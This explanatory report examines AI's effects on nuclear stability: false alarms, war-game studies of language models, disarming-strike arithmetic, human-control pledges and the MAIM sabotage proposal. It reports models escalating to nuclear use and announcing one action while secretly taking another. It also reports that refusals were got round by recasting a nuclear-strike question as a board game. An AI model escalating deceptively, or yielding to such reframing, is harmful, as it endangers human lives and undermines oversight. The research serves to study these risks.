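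Even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The experts' median estimate implies roughly a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear catastrophe between great powers. If that is the chance of a real attack, and the warning system never misses one but raises a serious false alarm every ten years, any given alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, that chance would still be only 9%.

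A more accurate warning system could still make accidental war more likely if leaders trusted its alarms more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old system gives a false alarm once every 10 years on average, and that leaders would launch in response to 1% of its false alarms. A mistaken launch would then happen on average once in 1,000 years. If a new system gave a false alarm only once every 100 years, but leaders trusted it so much that they would launch in response to 20% of its false alarms, a mistaken launch would happen on average once in 500 years, or twice as often.

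Automation bias is excessive trust in machine advice. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. He also cites the American Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war after trusting their system's identification. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI are especially prone to overconfidence in it, so training should help.

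### Less time and forged evidence

AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide by speeding up conventional warfare. If drones and software could defeat an army in hours, its government might fear losing its leaders or its nuclear weapons before it had time to think. It might then plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorize field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either policy would make a mistake harder to stop. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers already plan for sudden defeat in a conventional war, so faster fighting would not be an entirely new problem for them.

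Forged evidence could reach leaders through the news as well as military channels. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed a fake news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had them too. That story was crude text, but AI can now produce convincing video and audio of a president announcing an attack, along with thousands of accounts that appear to confirm it.

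A forgery would probably not cause a launch by itself, since governments can check it with satellites, spies and diplomats. It would do most harm if it came with a false alarm. Petrov doubted the warning on his screen partly because he could see no reason for a small American attack, and a fake broadcast could have suggested a reason.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects commanders under pressure to rely on machine recommendations, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) But he says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse.

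### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested what advice AI would give by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

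Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported the best-known recent experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

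In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. The next table gives the figures for each model, as a share of the 14 times it led a country.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
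|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

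The last column of the table is misleading. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, the model had chosen tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full nuclear exchange. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that they could only escalate the conflict.

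The scoring also rewarded aggression. Whichever side acted more forcefully on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and the game didn't penalize it for civilian deaths. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the deadlines' apparent effect.

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) calls tactical nuclear use "less common" than threats, yet quotes Payne's figure that it occurred in 95% of games. The two are easier to reconcile if we count moves instead of games. According to the forum post, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of nuclear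 use, 96% of games would include at least one such move.

### Later tests of nuclear advice

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single decision as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so Touchent presented the task as a board game, and all of them played.

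Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every situation and language, even when their side was already winning. For others, the launch rate depended on the language. When victory was already assured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% in English and 13% in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to think in, it launched in 93% of runs after reasoning in English and 37% after reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and human lives, which were not in the prompt.

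The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and the team varied which real country was making the decision. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

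Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since weaker countries rely more on nuclear threats.

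The models also gave the same answer in all five attempts at a crisis question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked twice could get very different advice.

The low rate of nuclear use could still add up to a substantial risk in a real crisis, which involves many decisions. If each of 31 independent moves carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. Real decisions are not independent, and Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions without playing a crisis through, so this calculation is only a reason not to compare their figure directly with Payne's.

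### What the games can show about real governments

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and Andrew Reddie, who designs war games, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make the decision. Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and shows of resolve, while few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them as training data.

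If this explanation is correct, models have learned how strategists write, not how leaders behave when the danger is real. A president in a crisis has advisers, allies and a family, and can telephone the enemy. None of the three 2026 experiments included a human leader who could ignore the advice or gave the same task to people for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does compare six models with human players in four geopolitical simulations, but the humans were business students.

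The results are still relevant to governments that use language models to draft options or summarise intelligence. A model whose recommendations depend on the language used, a deadline or chance gives poor advice, even if a person makes the final decision. Any government could test for this before using a model, but it would have to test the exact system it planned to use. A different model or set of instructions could behave differently, and developers have already replaced the models in these studies.

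### Who would take risks with AI?

Horowitz argues that a government's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely determine how it uses AI. A country that is sure it could retaliate after any attack has little to gain from faster but less reliable systems. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may risk an error to gain speed or guarantee retaliation.

This fits some of the evidence. The United States, with its hidden submarines, decided against an uncrewed version of its new nuclear bomber, the B-21. Russia, which worries about American conventional superiority, has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and its officials have discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than countries with safer arsenals. He adds that authoritarian rulers may also like machines because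 they distrust their own soldiers.

He also thinks the danger will change over time. At first, people may trust a new technology more than it deserves, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm. Their trust comes to match its performance only with experience.

Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. A handful of weapons programmes is too few to test his theory, and Russia has a large and varied arsenal that should already make it fairly confident. Countries could also lose confidence if AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, and those that are cautious today might then start to take more risks.

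### How AI could prevent a mistake

Tired, frightened and badly trained people make mistakes too, and good software could catch some of those mistakes. It could compare satellite, radar and other data within seconds and flag an attack that only one sensor had detected. Horowitz suggests that faster recognition could give leaders more time to think. Faster detection might save little time, since satellites already detect a launch within about a minute, but even two extra minutes would be valuable to a leader who has less than ten to decide.

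He also doubts that armed forces would rush to install unreliable systems, because they test equipment thoroughly and want to control their most destructive weapons. That is reassuring about launch systems, but less so about office software that summarises intelligence, because its summaries may reach a leader's briefing without anyone treating the software as part of a nuclear weapons system.

The forum post on Payne's games goes further and proposes AI that could veto or question a launch but never start one. This would address the right problem, since mistakenly waiting is usually easier to correct than mistakenly launching. But an enemy who hacked the veto could block retaliation, so governments that rely on deterrence would be reluctant to install one. A system that could only raise objections would carry less of that risk.

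### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not said so.

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. The word "informing" extends the American promise to warning and advice. But the promise does not exclude AI from either, and a tired officer who approves whatever the software reports could satisfy it.

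In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement that an official Chinese summary echoed (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, 2024). The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his full remarks). The agreement he described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but humans can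 be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. The two countries' written commitment on nuclear weapons is therefore still the one from 2024.

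None of these promises has a known means of verification. Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to check even with goodwill. Inspectors can count missiles, but no country will show a rival the software that runs its nuclear forces, and engineers could change it the day after an inspection.

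Horowitz still thinks a shared rule that people must make launch decisions would be worthwhile, because rivals have a common interest in avoiding accidents. He expects the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to accept it. North Korea is an example. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike.

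## Could AI destroy a country's ability to retaliate?

AI probably won't let one great power safely disarm another in the next ten years, as long as the two stay within about a year of each other in AI. A much larger lead could change that, especially against a country that keeps few weapons ready to fire. Fear of a disarming attack is dangerous even if the attack is impossible, because governments respond by building more weapons and preparing to launch them sooner.

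Second-strike capability also limits what a country can do with superior technology. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has little power to coerce Russia on issues Russia cares enough about. If AI removed the threat of retaliation, the leading country could dictate terms to everyone else.

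In the interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology policy at the White House, describe three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. An attacker would probably need all three. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in silos and on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

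### Submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. An American missile submarine can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. A hunter that found it would also have to keep following it. After six hours without contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres.

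AI could help find missile submarines by combining faint clues from many sensors, such as sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's magnetic field, and radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most discussed in this debate and found that only one, AI that analyses sounds picked up by passive sonar, could improve detection. He found that the gains so far are gradual, and he thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

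Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects more from satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large fleets of them. Some would use radar to find submarines' wakes, and others would use lasers to find submarines, even stationary ones, down to 200 metres in clear weather. Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, concludes that both methods would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

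A rough calculation shows the difficulty with lasers. If clear ocean water halves a beam's strength every 20 metres, only about a millionth of the light would survive a trip down to 200 metres and back, and only a tiny part of that would reach a satellite hundreds of kilometres up. Sanchez relied on unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough could prove him wrong, but it would have to involve sensors as well as AI.

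Better software also can't recover a signal that the sensors never captured. If a navy makes its sonar more sensitive, it gets more false alarms, and an enemy can add to them by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. These sensors should therefore help countries protect their own submarines before helping them hunt an enemy's.

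Some submarines are much safer than others. Cote (2019) writes that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones and leave port close to American allies. Both countries therefore keep them in waters near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten the American attack submarines that hunt them. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

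From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet missile submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. Such an advantage can last for years if the other side adapts slowly, although this one never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. The network could endanger American attack submarines there, but American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away and still reach their targets.

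### Mobile launchers and silos

AI is more likely to help find missiles on trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures from China's military parades can be used to train software to recognise the launchers. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and combining their data with ordinary images makes simple camouflage much less effective, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets*.

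Even so, a sighting goes out of date quickly. In the 20 minutes between a satellite pass and a warhead's arrival, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a 10-kilometre radius, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling its speed would quadruple the area. AI could shrink the area by predicting which roads the driver would take, so the attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

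The defender can respond cheaply, for example with tunnels, decoys and netting over roads. Russian military thinkers also regard Western commercial satellites as legitimate targets, according to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), and destroying some would open gaps in coverage. AI could improve the decoys too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by RAND's Edward Geist that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and help deterrence survive. The attacker's main problem, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), is to find and track every one of a country's mobile weapons in time.

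That problem is much smaller in peacetime, when Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons and an attacker would know roughly where to aim. In his longer essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but would still have to hit nearly everything else before anyone could launch.

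Silos protect missiles with concrete and steel rather than concealment. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how independent researchers found 320 new Chinese silos in satellite images in 2021. Aiming two warheads at each of the 350 or so silos in China's recent building programme would take about 700 warheads, nearly half the number that New START allowed the United States to deploy. Some silos may be empty, but the attacker could not safely assume which.

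Speed is the main threat to silos. According to Pimpale, a submarine near the coast could fire missiles on a low path, covering 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while the defending country's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He also expects more accurate missiles to destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That could make an attacker more willing to consider a strike.

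### Communications

An attacker could try to block the order to use nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American command network includes more than 150 systems, such as warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, and the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in the order could give an attacker time to destroy more launchers.

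Governments use several independent networks, some with little or no digital equipment. They also put some command posts 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Hackers could not test their software on the real target, and they would probably need to stay inside the networks for a long time before an attack. If the target country discovered them, it might conclude that war was about to begin.

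Cutting off a government's communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose. These arrangements help deterrence survive a successful attack on communications, but they leave a grave decision to people who may have very little information.

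### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has the same probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100. For the last column of the table, each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and missile defences stop 80% of the warheads.

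| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands, with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

If a country had about 100 launchers and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation. Even at 99%, the attacker would have only about a 37% chance of destroying every launcher. If the country also had five submarines at sea, each with a 10% chance of escaping, the chance of destroying all the launchers and submarines would be about 22%.

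In reality, launchers would often survive or be destroyed together. Suppose the attacker's tracking system has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely, which would leave all 100 launchers intact. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%.

A shared weakness on the defender's side would also help the attacker. If a cyber attack had a 20% chance of blocking the launch order to every launcher, the chance of no retaliation at the 95% level would rise from 0.6% to about 20%. A hidden fault in the attacker's software would lower its chance of success. If the 99% figure held only when the software worked, and the software had a 10% chance of failing and letting many launchers escape, the chance of destroying all 100 would fall from 37% to 33%. An attacker cannot measure these shared risks by testing its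 weapons one at a time.

Missile defence helps an attacker because its strike no longer has to destroy everything. In the table, adding defences that stop 80% of warheads to a strike with a 95% success rate helps as much as raising that rate to 99%. The benefit shrinks if missiles carry several warheads. If each surviving missile carries three warheads instead of one, the chance that the same strike and defences let none through falls from 37% to about 8%.

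### Could missile defence stop the survivors?

Current American defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96% chance of stopping it, if the attempts were independent. But the 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads, and there would still be more than a one in three chance that at least one got through.

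He suggests that AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number has to be large because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a launch. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) uses this ratio to estimate the size and cost of the space-based part of Golden Dome, the missile defence system the Trump administration is planning. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

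AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But rivals can hide or falsify the test data that the software would learn from, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Russia has designed its Sarmat missile to approach over Antarctica, and its Poseidon torpedo would avoid missile defences altogether. A country could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

### How large a lead would be enough?

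Pimpale's argument is about the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can always afford to add retaliatory missiles faster than an attacker can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 for the attacker alone, the attacker would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. A country with a large enough lead could then build the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones for a disarming strike in two to five years.

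The accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly, the two rocket companies Pimpale cites, suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of their spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three if AI eliminated all of it. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper components and production. Pimpale expects this because they also involve a lot of office work. But in his example, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The attacker would need a cut closer to a hundredfold, and even then decoys and the absentee ratio could cancel much of the advantage.

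Lalwani and Winter-Levy think dangerous periods arise if AI produces military advantages faster than a rival can adapt. They expect deterrence to hold in most other circumstances, because hiding weapons is easier than finding them and often needs no advanced technology. Deploying tens of thousands of new satellites would also give a rival years of warning. But the rival might not notice if a country's software suddenly became much better at finding launchers in intelligence the country already had.

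Pimpale agrees that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks a country with better AI could find ways around them even faster. He also suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something else, such as data centres. That would make a surprise attack more plausible, though spies could expose the plan, and it would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

The size of the lead in AI matters most. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, and the construction programme he describes takes at least two years. Unless the lead grew, China would have equally capable AI before the United States had finished building. The lead could grow if AI began to speed up its own development, or if secrecy stopped ideas from spreading between countries. Pimpale doesn't assume superintelligence, so a sudden gap is more likely than his figures imply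 if Musk is right that superintelligence will arrive within about five years.

They also disagree about how sure an attacker would have to be. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this, then risk the country's cities on an operation that nobody could fully rehearse. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack.

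Pimpale thinks missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike, and that authoritarian rulers or countries already at war may accept the loss of a city or two. Nuclear strategists have an old disagreement over whether limiting such losses is useful. Many academics say that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is of little use if the rest can devastate your country, but American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as worth planning for. If AI made the smaller loss look achievable, leaders who think that difference matters might take greater risks in a crisis.

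On present evidence, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger case for the next few years. Pimpale's argument requires several difficult projects to succeed at once, and the most detailed research contradicts his most important claim, that submarines could be found from space. His argument is more convincing for an attack on China than for one on the United States, because China's weapons are less ready to fire.

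### The danger of fearing a first strike

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, perhaps only 34 of them with operational forces. China keeps nearly all the others in storage, which reduces the danger of an accidental launch but means a surprise attack could hit most of the arsenal before crews had loaded the warheads onto missiles. In a crisis, China might therefore want to load them early, which the United States could mistake for preparations to attack.

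China is already changing its forces in ways that would make such an attack harder. It has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either Russia or the United States. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, says China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, although the Pentagon's published figure is only "more than 100". The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find no evidence that China will match the American arsenal, since even an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 is less than half the current US stockpile.

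AI is unlikely to be the main reason for this expansion, which was well under way by 2021. Fear for the survival of its forces is probably one reason, though analysts also suggest a desire for status or superiority. Recent wars may have strengthened that fear. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites estimates that a Ukrainian drone attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Those aircraft stood in the open, so the attack is weak evidence about the safety of submarines or silos.

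The launcher arithmetic helps explain why such fears lead to larger arsenals. If an attacker improves its chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 99%, the defender needs 500 launchers instead of 100 to keep five survivors on average. At 99.9%, the defender needs 5,000. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicted arms races for this reason. The attacker may in turn see the new weapons as a threat, and SIPRI reports that advocates of a stronger American arsenal already cite China's deployments.

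Russia and the United States have less reason to fear a disarming strike, because they keep many of their warheads ready to launch. Russian analysts are still alarmed by radar satellites that can see through camouflage, according to FPRI. Russia's new weapons should make retaliation harder to stop, but the Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and most of its test launches have failed. The next American missile submarine is about 17 months behind schedule, and the replacement for the Minuteman missile will cost 81% more than planned.

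A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may also plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. China is building an early-warning system, and Asia Times' *China's new nuke posture puts US on notice* describes the country as moving toward launch on warning. This would protect its silo-based missiles without adding more, but would make false alarms more dangerous.

Governments could instead give more people, or machines, the authority to retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Like Perimeter, such a system would make retaliation more certain but a mistake harder to stop. Fear of a rival's AI could be enough for a government to justify building one.

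Other responses carry less of this risk. Quieter submarines, tunnels and independent communication lines protect a country's weapons without forcing its leaders to decide sooner. A treaty could also limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would give it up, so a treaty would be easiest to negotiate while neither side is sure who will be ahead.

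## Would states go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence?

States are unlikely to deliberately start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence while both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is much more likely, because it is cheap and a government can deny it. The larger danger is that sabotage escalates, or that fear of each other's AI makes another dispute, such as one over Taiwan, harder to settle.

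### Why a country might prefer to fight now

A preventive war is one that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. If a government expects a rival's AI to leave it powerless, it may fight while it still has a chance.

The rival could try to avoid war by promising never to use its AI as a weapon. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises can fail even when a war would hurt both sides. Once the rival is much stronger, nobody can make it keep its word. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would do little to reassure Russia.

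Suppose that two countries each hold half of something worth 1 in total. One of them expects to keep only 0.1 if the other builds superintelligence. If it fought now, it would win half on average, but the war would cost it 0.3, leaving 0.2. Let q be the chance that the rival succeeds if there is no war. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.5 − 0.4q

War is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4q, where q is the probability that the rival succeeds, so war is the better choice only if q is above 75%. If nuclear retaliation raised the losses from war to 0.9, war would be worth −0.4. Waiting would then always be the better choice, because it is worth at least 0.1 even if the rival is certain to succeed.

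The answer depends heavily on what the country expects if it loses the race. The table repeats the calculation for two worse outcomes, with an arbitrary value of −1 for everyone's death.

| Outcome if the rival succeeds | A war costing 0.3 pays if q is above | A war costing 0.9 pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps 0.1 | 75% | Never |
| The country keeps nothing | 60% | Never |
| The AI kills everyone | 20% | 60% |

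A government that fears defeat therefore has little reason to risk a nuclear war, but one that expects extinction might.

The example makes war look more attractive than it usually would be, because it assumes the attack is certain to stop the rival's project for good. If the attack had a 75% chance of success or less, a war costing 0.3 would never be better than waiting in the original case. The example also assumes the attacker knows what the war will cost. Suppose the attacker is certain that the rival will otherwise succeed, but unsure whether the war will stay conventional and cost 0.3 or turn nuclear and cost 0.9. It should still wait if it thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is above one in six.

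Real leaders do not decide this way. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride could make them refuse a compromise that would leave their people better off. They also have options short of war. If there were no risk of escalation, a cyberattack that left the attacker 0.02 worse off and had a 30% chance of stopping the project would be worthwhile at any q above 17%. That is why the most discussed proposal for handling this problem begins with sabotage.

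### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and that no country would try, knowing this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

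A government would start by spying on the rival's project. If it saw a threat, it could sabotage the project in secret, for example by getting an insider to spoil a training run. It could then move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. Missile strikes on data centres would be the last resort, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that they would risk further military escalation.

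Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep this from escalating. Governments would tell one another what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities so that strikes would kill fewer people, and let rivals see what the data centres were doing. The clearest trigger would be recursive self-improvement without human researchers, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

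*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) might need some such threat. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the upfront cost. If π is 50%, I is 1 and D is 10, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 12. If D doubles to 20, that threshold rises to 22. The prospect of a worse nuclear war therefore makes an attacker more cautious.

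In the paper's model of the AGI race, a worse potential disaster doesn't make countries more cautious. A country that stops its own project is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, so it gains no safety by waiting. MAIM is meant to change this by penalizing countries for racing.

### Would the threats work?

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and concludes that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

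**Red lines.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth fighting over. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without precise ones. For example, American generals have suggested they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

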